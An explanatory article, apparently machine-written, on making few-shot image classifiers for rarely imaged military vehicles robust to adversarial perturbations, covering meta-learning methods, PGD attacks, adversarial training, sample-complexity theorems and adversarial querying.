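# Adversarially robust few-shot learning for rarely imaged vehicle classes

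## Learning a class from a few images, and attacks on image classifiers

In few-shot learning, a classifier has to recognise a new category from a handful of labelled examples, typically one or five. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered the input to cause a wrong one. A vehicle recognition system may need both. Its builders may have thousands of images of common trucks but only five of a rare missile launcher. An opponent who wants the launcher to be classified as a truck may be able to alter what the sensor records, or the image file before it reaches the classifier.

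Some vehicles are rare in the data because labelling is expensive and requires expertise, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in synthetic aperture radar (SAR, radar that forms an image by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path). The survey adds that real collections have long tails, with common targets far outnumbering rare ones, and that this biases a classifier towards the common classes. The shortage is worse for military subjects. *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026) lists them among the cases where additional data remain scarce, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a large radar data set, lists closed access and single collection conditions among the faults of earlier data sets.

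Retraining a network on the five images would make it overfit badly, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). Most few-shot methods therefore train mainly on well-sampled *base classes*, then learn the *novel classes* from the few examples available.

### One task from support images to score

In few-shot learning, the *way* of a task is the number of classes the classifier must choose among, and the *shot* is the number of labelled examples of each class. A five-way, five-shot task therefore comes with 25 labelled images, the *support set*. A network called the *feature extractor* turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers known as features. A small classifier called the *head* is then fitted to the 25 vectors and their labels.

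The *query set* contains further images of the same five classes, with their labels withheld. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, use 15 per class at test time, or 75 in total. The extractor turns each image into a vector, the head assigns that vector to a class, and the task's score is the share of the 75 classified correctly. This score is noisy because it depends on which classes and support images were drawn, so researchers average over many tasks. Snell and colleagues use 600 tasks, and Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, use 10,000.

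Few-shot learning methods are usually tested on two image datasets, Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes from ImageNet, with 600 images per class, each 84 by 84 pixels. CIFAR-FS, which Bertinetto and colleagues introduced, has the same number of classes and images, but its images come from CIFAR-100 and are 32 by 32 pixels. Both datasets use 64 classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing, so no test class appears in training.

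So "few-shot" describes only the novel classes. A model that learns a new class from five examples has already trained on 38,400 photographs of 64 base classes, whereas MSTAR, the public radar set used in most of the vehicle research, covers ten military vehicles.

### The two loops of meta-learning

Meta-learning prepares the network by rehearsal. Each rehearsal, or *episode*, is a small practice task with its own support and query sets, and the training program draws it from the base classes. An inner loop adapts the model to the episode's support set. An outer loop then measures the adapted model's loss on the query set (the loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse) and changes the underlying weights so that the next adaptation will turn out better. For a batch of $n$ episodes with support sets $S_i$ and query sets $Q_i$:

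$$\theta_i = A(\theta, S_i), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(F_{\theta_i}, Q_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, $A$ for the adaptation procedure, $F_{\theta_i}$ for the adapted model and $\gamma$ for the step size. The gradient runs back through $A$, so the update accounts for how a change in the extractor would have changed the head learned from the support set. Training therefore favours features from which a head can learn with very little data. $A$ must be differentiable and require little enough compute to run thousands of times. After training, only the inner loop runs for a novel class.

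Training episodes can have more classes, or more images per class, than the test. Snell and colleagues got better five-way results by training on 20-way episodes, and conjectured that the harder choice forces the model to make finer distinctions. Lee and colleagues found that training with 15 shots on Mini-ImageNet improved results at both one and five shots.

### How four learners adapt

**MAML** (model-agnostic meta-learning) changes every weight in the network for each new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, take one or more gradient steps on the support set,

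$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(F_\theta, S),$$

and use the outer loop to find a starting point $\theta$ from which such steps lead quickly to good predictions. Since $\theta'$ already contains a gradient, the outer update has to differentiate a gradient, which costs an extra backward pass. The other three learners leave the extractor alone at test time and fit only a head.

**ProtoNet** (prototypical networks) has the simplest head. It averages the feature vectors of each class's support images into a class centre, the prototype:

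$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

where $S_k$ is the support set of class $k$ and $f$ is the extractor. A query image goes to the class with the nearest centre, and the class probabilities come from the squared distances:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(x) - c_k\|^2)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-\|f(x) - c_j\|^2)}$$

Suppose the extractor produces two features and the task has two classes. Five truck images land at (1, 4), (2, 5), (1, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2), so the truck centre is (2, 4). Five launcher images land at (6, 1), (7, 2), (5, 3), (6, 2) and (6, 2), so the launcher centre is (6, 2). A query image at (4.5, 3) has a squared distance of 7.25 from the truck centre and 3.25 from the launcher centre. The formula gives "launcher" a probability of 98%.

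The truck at (4, 2) is atypical, perhaps because a tree half hides it. Without it, the truck centre would be at (1.5, 4.5). With five examples, one atypical image moves the centre by a fifth of the distance between that image and the centre of the other four. With 500 examples, it would barely move the centre.

**R2-D2** (Ridge Regression Differentiable Discriminator), from Bertinetto and colleagues, fits a linear map from features to classes by least squares. Stack the support vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let each row of $Y$ hold a 1 in the column of the true class and zeros elsewhere. The head is the matrix $W$ that minimises $\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$, where the second term penalises large weights and so restrains overfitting. A formula gives the answer directly:

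$$W = X^{T}(XX^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$$

Having few examples keeps the matrix inversion small. The Mini-ImageNet features in their experiments have 72,576 entries, so the textbook solution would invert a 72,576 by 72,576 matrix. The version above inverts a matrix with one row per support image, which is 25 by 25 in a five-way, five-shot task. A scale and an offset, both learned in the outer loop, turn the regression's outputs into scores suitable for classification.

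**MetaOptNet**, from Lee and colleagues, uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide gap between classes. It looks for one weight vector $w_k$ per class by solving

$$\min_{\{w_k\},\,\{\xi_n\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \|w_k\|^2 + C\sum_n \xi_n$$

subject to the condition that each support image's score for its true class beats its score for every other class by at least $1 - \xi_n$. The slack $\xi_n \ge 0$ lets an awkward image violate the gap at a price set by $C$. Demanding a fixed gap in score while keeping the weights small amounts to demanding a wide margin between the feature vectors. The problem is convex with a single optimum, so the outer loop can compute its gradient from the optimum itself without retracing the solver's steps. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, with the same 12-layer extractor, this head scored 78.63% against 75.60% for class averages, and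 it added roughly 30% to 50% to the running time.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

All of those scores are for images that nobody has tampered with. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* for an image with a deliberately chosen change that is too small to notice but alters the network's prediction. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, is a pair of panda photographs that look identical to a person, although the network labels only one correctly.

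The *perturbation budget*, written $\epsilon$, limits the size of the change $\delta$ made to an image. The usual rule, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, allows every pixel value to change, but none by more than $\epsilon$. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. The rule is a proxy for whether the changed image looks the same to a person. It applies to tampering with a digital image, and someone who paints or covers a real vehicle faces quite different limits.

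*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effectiveness of a 3% change to the number of pixels. Consider a linear score $w \cdot x$ over $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. A Mini-ImageNet photograph has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 colour values. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, moving each value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 6.6. Random noise of the same size per value mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.05.

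Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. Their experiments on handwritten digits fit that account. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images. Training on random noise left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

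In the two-feature example, the attacker needs to change the pixels so that the launcher's features move from (4.5, 3) to (3.5, 3). The centres stay fixed, but the two distances swap, so the head assigns a 98% probability to truck.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that it comes close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

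$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss on the true label $y$. The attack moves each value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, run 20 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A pixel value can cross its whole permitted range in eight steps, so 20 steps give the attack room to reverse direction.

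To compute the gradient, this attacker must know the network's weights and, in a few-shot task, the head derived from the support set. Here the attacker alters only the query images, but could also corrupt the support images, as *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) describes.

*Adversarial training* builds the attack into the training of the classifier. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

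$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change $\delta$ that most increases the current model's loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images and then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed versions. With seven PGD steps per batch, this takes several times as much computation as normal training.

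Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR10, a ten-class photograph set, Mądry and colleagues' large network scored 95.2% on unaltered images after normal training. After adversarial training at a budget of 8 brightness levels, it scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. They called the 45.8% significant but "still far from satisfactory", although the network had thousands of training images per class.

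### Reading clean and robust accuracy

*Clean accuracy* is the score on unaltered images, and *robust accuracy* is the score after a stated attack has altered them. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the two have to be reported together. For example, one CIFAR10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that stronger combinations of attacks often produce lower scores.

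In a five-way task with equal numbers of query images per class, random guessing scores 20%, and changing the images cannot lower that score because the guesses don't depend on them. A program that always answers "truck" also scores 20% on both clean and attacked images. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks collapse into giving one fixed answer like this when they trained them against PGD.

Random guessing in a five-way task gives 20% accuracy, so a robust accuracy of 30% is only one eighth of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy. Accuracy can also fall below 20%, which means the attacker is steering the classifier to wrong answers.

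### Undefended few-shot learners under attack

Goldblum and colleagues trained ProtoNet, R2-D2 and MetaOptNet without attacks, and then attacked the query images with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Learner | Mini-ImageNet, one-shot, clean | Mini-ImageNet, five-shot, clean | CIFAR-FS, one-shot, clean | CIFAR-FS, five-shot, clean | Robust accuracy in all four settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 43.26% | 70.23% | 59.56% | 79.66% | 0.00% |
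| R2-D2 | 55.22% | 73.02% | 68.36% | 82.81% | 0.00% |
| MetaOptNet | 60.65% | 78.12% | 70.99% | 84.11% | 0.00% |

Each figure is based on 150,000 query images, so 0.00% means at most seven correct answers. Goldblum and colleagues put the standard error below 0.13 percentage points. This is a little optimistic because their formula treats the images as independent, although images in the same task share a support set, but no plausible correction would change the near-zero results. The original papers reported five-shot Mini-ImageNet accuracies of 68.20% for ProtoNet, 68.4% for R2-D2 and 78.63% for MetaOptNet, and the versions Goldblum and colleagues tested were about as accurate or better before the attack.

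Normal training gives no protection at this attack budget, whether the classifier learns from many labels or few. In *CÆNL* (2026), a study of active learning (where an algorithm chooses which images people should label), the final undefended networks classified at most one of 5,000 attacked images correctly, even where clean accuracy had improved. The zero scores of few-shot classifiers therefore cannot show that a shortage of examples makes them more vulnerable, although *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* states that it does. Whether scarcity makes the *defence* harder is a separate question, and the more important one for rare vehicles.

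Accuracy under attack also depends on the kind of image. On five-shot Mini-ImageNet, a normally trained MAML model scored 60.25% on clean images and 0.03% under attack, yet on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, Goldblum and colleagues measured 82.28% under attack. They consider Omniglot an easier data set, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that results from photographs will hold for radar images, where accuracy could be higher or lower.

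Goldblum and colleagues tested whether a model could be made robust while adapting to the support set, which would avoid the computation needed for adversarial training over the base classes. When they added seven-step PGD to MAML's adaptation at test time, robust accuracy on five-shot Mini-ImageNet rose from 0.03% to 1.55%, and clean accuracy fell from 60.25% to 32.45%. MetaOptNet's wide margin did not help either. That margin separates feature vectors, but the attacker changes pixels, and an extractor trained only on clean photographs can turn a change of a few brightness levels into a feature shift larger than the margin. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that the extractor itself has to be trained on attacked images. Their method, adversarial querying, attacks the query images in each training episode.

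## Theory: how many examples a robust classifier needs

For simple kinds of data, it can be proved that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a two-class problem in which one labelled example is enough to classify unaltered inputs accurately, but the number needed for robust classification grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. Their learner has only those examples, whereas a few-shot learner has already trained on base classes. Later researchers have proved theorems about how many of the extra examples that training can replace.

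### The two-class Gaussian model

An input in this model is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, which stand in for pixel values. The two classes have the labels $+1$ and $-1$, and their centres mirror each other: $\theta^*$ for the positive class and $-\theta^*$ for the negative class. A fair coin decides the label $y$ of each example, and every coordinate then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

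$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

The centre has length $\|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The learner does not know $\theta^*$, but multiplying an example from either class by its label gives a noisy copy of it. The number of examples $n$ therefore counts both classes, so a two-way, five-shot task has $n = 10$.

The simplest learner averages those noisy copies and classifies a new input by the sign of a weighted sum:

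$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad \text{predicted label} = \mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)$$

This is close to ProtoNet's nearest-centre rule, with raw inputs in place of learned features.

### Why one example can be enough without an attacker

With $n = 1$ and a large $\sigma$, each coordinate of $w$ is mostly noise, but the score $w \cdot x$ sums over $d$ coordinates. The signal terms all have the correct sign and add up to $\theta^* \cdot \theta^* = d$ on average. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a spread of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{d}$. The ratio of signal to spread is then $\sqrt{d}/\sigma^2$, which stays constant as $d$ grows if $\sigma$ grows like $d^{1/4}$.

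Schmidt and colleagues prove that if $\sigma \le c\,d^{1/4}$, where $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $d$, then with high probability the classifier built from a single example has an error of at most 1%.

### The attacker's gain

The score $w \cdot x$ is linear, so the attacker's best move is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described: shift every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction set by its weight's sign. The attacker's gain, the amount by which this lowers the score for the true class, is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The classifier survives the attack only if

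$$y\,(w \cdot x) > \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

The left-hand side is the clean margin, and it averages $d$ however many examples the learner has. Errors in $w$ have random signs, so they largely cancel in the margin. They do not cancel in $\|w\|_1$, because the attacker picks the direction of each change to suit the error. When noise dominates, a coordinate of $w$ has an average absolute value of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, and the margin exceeds the gain on average only if

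$$d > \epsilon\, d\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$$

With $\sigma = c\,d^{1/4}$, the condition becomes $n > (2c^2/\pi)\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, so for fixed $c$ and $\epsilon$ the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the dimension. The more noise a problem can have while still being learnable from one clean example, the more examples the learner has to average before an attacker has no errors left to exploit.

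A 128 by 128 image has $d = 16{,}384$ pixels. If every coordinate of $\theta^*$ equals 1, the noise is 5.66 (half of $d^{1/4}$), and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the clean margin averages 16,384.

| Examples $n$ | Average size of a coordinate of $w$ | Attacker's gain | Spread of the clean margin | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.58 | 37,600 | 4,200 | above 99.9% | about 0% |
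| 5 | 2.17 | 17,800 | 2,000 | above 99.9% | 24% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 13,500 | 1,500 | above 99.9% | 97% |

With five examples, the attacker's gain still exceeds the average margin by about 0.7 of the spread, so only the 24% of inputs with unusually large margins are classified correctly under attack. With ten, the average margin exceeds the gain by almost two spreads. The one-example and five-example classifiers are almost perfect on clean inputs, but under attack they do worse than always answering "+1", which would score 50% under any attack. For a classifier that used $\theta^*$ exactly, the attacker's gain would be only 8,192 and the attack would almost never succeed, so the low scores come entirely from errors in estimating the centre.

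The number of examples needed depends on the noise and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. Halving $\epsilon$ to 0.25 raises robust accuracy to about 29% with one example and above 99.9% with five. Doubling the noise to 11.31 with $\epsilon$ back at 0.5 cuts robust accuracy to about 7% with ten examples and clean accuracy to 84% with one. The jump between five and ten examples comes from the chosen numbers and does not predict results on photographs or radar images.

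### Upper and lower bounds

For the averaging classifier, Schmidt and colleagues prove that the robust error is at most 1%, with high probability, under the same assumptions on $\theta^*$ and $\sigma$, if

$$n \ge \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } \epsilon \le \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \\[2pt] c_2\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \le \epsilon \le \tfrac14 \end{cases}$$

(The worked example lies outside this range, so its figures come from calculating the margins directly.)

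Their main theorem is a lower bound for every learning algorithm, however clever. Let $\sigma = c_1 d^{1/4}$, and draw the centre at random from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$. The expected robust error is then at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, practically no better than guessing, whenever

$$n \le c_2\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

Apart from the constants $c_2$, which may differ, the two bounds differ only by a factor of $\log d$. Within this model, the square-root growth therefore comes from the problem itself, not from a weakness of averaging.

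In the proof, the attacker looks at the same $n$ examples as the learner and computes the best estimate of the centre. A learner with few examples has a very uncertain estimate, which shrinks towards zero. If every coordinate of that shrunken estimate is smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract it from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then look alike to anyone who has seen only those examples. The attacker needs just one perturbation per class and does not have to know which classifier the learner chose. This argument gives a more exact form of the bound:

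$$\text{expected robust error} \;\ge\; \frac12\,\Pr_{v \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I)}\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon\right]$$

At $d = 16{,}384$, $\sigma = 5.66$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is practically zero even for $n = 1$, so the lower bound does not rule out an algorithm that beats averaging in the worked example. At $\sigma = 11.31$, the right-hand side is almost exactly one half for $n = 1$, so no algorithm could do better on average than guessing under attack.

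### What might let real images escape

Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons why real images could be easier than the model. The noise in real images may be much smaller than the model assumes, and an algorithm may have prior information about the centre. The lower bound averages over centres drawn at random, so it does not apply to an algorithm that works only for the centres that occur in practice.

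The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In their second model, every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, and noise flips some of the values. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. But rounding each value to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single example is then enough. They also tested this approach on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, where a thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of training images a robust network needed. On CIFAR10 photographs, it made no significant difference.

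Unlabelled images can also reduce the number of labelled examples a robust classifier needs. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into ordinary classification error and instability, meaning how often a perturbation changes the prediction. Instability can be measured without labels, and they show that robust learning can be almost as easy as standard learning given enough unlabelled data. This helps when labelling is the bottleneck, but much less when few images of the vehicle exist.

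### How training on base classes could lower the cost

Few-shot learning relies on prior information. If training on the base classes has already produced a robust feature extractor, the five new images are needed only to fit a head on a few hundred features, which has far fewer parameters to get wrong than a classifier on raw pixels.

The Gaussian example shows the size of the effect. Suppose we learn from the base classes that the 16,384 coordinates fall into 256 blocks of 64, and that a class centre has the same value throughout each block. An extractor can then average each block. The signal in each of the 256 features is still 1, but the noise drops by a factor of eight, to 0.71. The attacker can still move each feature by only 0.5. With a single example, the clean margin averages 256 with a spread of about 18, and the attacker can reduce it by about 134. Robust accuracy is therefore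 above 99.9%, compared with about 0% from a single example on the raw coordinates.

This worked partly because the averaging kept small changes in the input from growing into large changes in the features. An extractor trained only on clean images does not limit that growth. It also worked because the new class had the same block structure as the base classes. If the centre of a new class varied within the blocks, averaging would erase part of what distinguishes the class, and more examples for the head would not restore it.

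### Proven rates for a shared robust representation

Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, prove how fast the robust error on a new task can fall when that task shares a representation with earlier tasks. They consider $t$ source tasks with $n$ labelled examples each, and a target task with $m$ examples. A representation $h$ maps $d$ input values to $k$ features, and a head $f$ maps the features to a prediction. The first stage adversarially trains one shared $h$ and a separate head for each source task. The second stage freezes $h$ and adversarially trains a new head on the $m$ target examples. Freezing the representation also helped in the few-shot experiments of Goldblum and colleagues. The few-shot learners described earlier fit their heads to clean support images, so the theorem covers a slightly different procedure.

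The theorem needs all the tasks to draw their inputs from the same distribution and to differ only in how the labels depend on them. One true representation $h^*$ must underlie every task, with a head for each task that is the best of its class. The loss must be bounded, neither it nor the networks may change too abruptly as their inputs change, and the attack must stay within the range of valid inputs. The source tasks must also be diverse enough to expose any flaw in a representation that would matter for the target. Watkins and colleagues express this last condition as an inequality that has to hold for every candidate representation $h'$:

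$$\inf_{f'} R_{\text{tar}}(f', h') - R_{\text{tar}}(f_0^*, h^*) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\nu}\Big(\inf_{f'} R_{\text{src}}(f', h') - R_{\text{src}}(f^*, h^*)\Big) + \eta$$

Here $R_{\text{tar}}$ and $R_{\text{src}}$ are the average losses under attack on the target and source tasks, and each infimum is taken over the heads for $h'$. A representation that is nearly as good as $h^*$ on the source tasks is therefore at most slightly worse than $h^*$ on the target. If $\nu$ is small or the slack $\eta$ is large, performance on the source tasks is a poor predictor of performance on the target.

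Under these conditions, and with $\nu$ and $\eta$ left out for readability, the excess robust loss on the target task shrinks at the rate

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(\mathcal F)}{n} + \frac{d\,C(\mathcal H)}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{k\,C(\mathcal F_0)}{m}}\right)$$

where $C(\cdot)$ measures how complex a family of functions is ($\mathcal H$ for representations, $\mathcal F$ and $\mathcal F_0$ for source and target heads) and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. The large input dimension $d$ appears only over the plentiful source examples. The scarce target examples have to pay only for the $k$ features. If some representation and heads in the chosen families reach zero robust loss, the square roots disappear and the excess loss falls faster, in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

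More source tasks reduce the second term under the first root but not the first term, which depends on the number of examples per task. An earlier result by Deng and colleagues (2021), which Watkins and colleagues summarise, has no such term. For a shared linear projection with linear heads, its rate is $\sqrt{k/m} + \sqrt{k^2 d/(nt)}$, so more tasks can make up for fewer examples in each.

These results give no useful guarantee at five shots. Alongside the terms above, the full bound for such losses contains $8b\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/m}$, where $b$ is the largest possible loss and the guarantee holds with probability $1 - 2\delta$. A five-way, five-shot task has $m = 25$, so at 90% confidence this term is about $3.1b$. It falls below $b$ only with more than 236 target examples. The source term is also large. Mini-ImageNet has 38,400 base-class images with 21,168 input values each, so $d/(nt)$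 is already about 0.55 before it is multiplied by the complexity of a deep network, and vehicle data sets have far fewer base classes.

The assumption that all tasks share one input distribution also fits few-shot classification badly. Telling trucks from tanks and telling launchers from radar vans involve different images, not just different labels for the same images. The theorem still supports the general argument that, with robust training on diverse base tasks, most of the data needed for robustness can come from those tasks instead of the new class.

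### Transformers that adapt from examples in their input

Another line of theory covers in-context learning, which doesn't require fitting a head. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes labelled examples and a query together as one input and predicts the query's label without changing its weights. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses a single-layer transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. During pretraining, the attacker alters only the query and the labelled examples stay clean, as in adversarial querying.

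In each pretraining task, one coordinate equals the label $y$, and the others are weakly correlated with it, taking values between 0 and $\lambda y$ with $\lambda < 1$. The strong coordinate changes from task to task. An attack of about size $\lambda$ can flip the signs of the weak coordinates but not the strong one.

The transformer's optimal weights can be solved for exactly. After standard pretraining, the transformer adds up the query's coordinates with equal weights, and the labelled examples affect only the scale of the answer. An attacker can reverse the sign of that sum by shifting many weak coordinates slightly. After adversarial pretraining at a suitable budget, the transformer uses the labelled examples to weight each coordinate separately, giving more weight to coordinates that were large and agreed with the label in those examples.

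New tasks may have several strong features of size $\alpha$, many weak ones of size $\beta$, and some irrelevant ones. If we ignore constants and irrelevant features, the standard model becomes vulnerable to an attack of size $\beta$ once the ratio of weak to strong features reaches $\alpha/\beta$. The adversarially pretrained model stays robust up to a ratio of $(\alpha/\beta)^2$. For strong features of 160 brightness levels and weak ones of 8, these thresholds are 20 and 400.

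If the attack used in pretraining is strong enough, the optimal weights are all zero and the transformer gives no answer. The one-layer design causes this failure, because a simple rule that reads the label off the largest coordinate would withstand changes of up to 0.5 in the pretraining tasks. The adversarially pretrained model also needs more labelled examples to match the standard model's clean accuracy. The guarantee applies to the average margin, which can be positive even when the attacker succeeds on many queries.

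Tests on real images show that the model is far from a working classifier. The tests used two classes at a time, so guessing would score 50%. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 4% to 72% on MNIST but only from 21% to 34% on CIFAR10, where clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64%.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) removes some of these limits. Its tasks are Gaussian problems that share a pattern of signal and noise but point in random directions, and the attack has a limited Euclidean length. The benchmark is the lowest robust error that any classifier could reach with full knowledge of the task. With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ labelled examples, the adversarially trained transformer's robust error exceeds this benchmark by at most order $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$, provided that the transformer has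 at least one layer for each distinct noise level among the directions that carry signal. If there are two or more such levels, the error after standard pretraining stays above the benchmark by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data.

In this setting, Kumano proves that getting within the same fixed distance of the best possible error takes one labelled example for clean prediction but on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ for robust prediction, the same square root that Schmidt and colleagues found. This is consistent with the multi-task theorem, in which the number of target examples depends on $k$, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Kumano's tasks point in random directions, so pretraining gives no information about where the centre of a new class lies, whereas Watkins and colleagues assume that the source tasks show which few features matter. The number of examples a robust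 learner needs for a new vehicle therefore depends on how much of what identifies the vehicle is already present in the base classes.

In Kumano's simulations with 100 input values, robust accuracy after adversarial training was 67.8% with 10 labelled examples, 75.5% with 50 and 77.6% with 1,000. He also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of photograph classes, giving them 50 examples of each class. On held-out classes from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Guessing between two classes would give about 50%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The attacker in these photograph tests changed compressed image features rather than pixels, so the percentages are not comparable with results at 8/255.

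### From the theorems to deep networks and photographs

Experiments on real images agree with the direction of the Gaussian result. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR10 until it classified every training image correctly under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of clean ones. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which a larger training set lowers a robust model's accuracy on clean data.

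The formulas do not give the number of shots needed to classify real photographs. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so an image of 16,384 pixels contains far fewer than 16,384 independent measurements, and a vehicle class seen from many angles is not a single centre with noise that is equal in all directions. Nobody knows the values of $\sigma$, $k$ or $\nu$ for a collection of vehicle images in advance. Neither a lower bound for random Gaussian centres nor an upper bound that requires hundreds of examples proves that five photographs are too few.

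The main theorems on pretraining assume that training finds the best possible weights against the worst perturbation of a linear classifier, which has an exact formula. With a deep extractor, PGD may not find the worst perturbation, and training may not find the best weights. The network may therefore be less robust than the ideal learner in the theorems.

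## Experiments with attacks placed inside few-shot training

Goldblum and colleagues measured in experiments how much robustness a deep network gets from training on base classes with *adversarial querying* (AQ), their method of attacking the query images during training. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly funded the work through its GARD and QED programmes, although the experiments used only photographs and handwritten characters.

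### The objective and one episode

AQ looks for starting weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

This is the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues, except that the attacked network has weights $A(\theta,S)$ instead of $\theta$. The attack therefore targets the classifier after it has adapted to the support set $S$. Since $A$ can be any differentiable adaptation procedure, AQ works with ProtoNet, R2-D2, MetaOptNet and MAML.

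The training program approximates the solution by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a few base classes, and take a support set and a query set from their images.
2. Adapt to the clean support images. For R2-D2, this means fitting the ridge-regression head to the support vectors.
3. Run PGD on the query images, against the adapted classifier, to raise the loss on their true labels.
4. Change $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the attacked query images, with the gradient running back through the adaptation in step 2.

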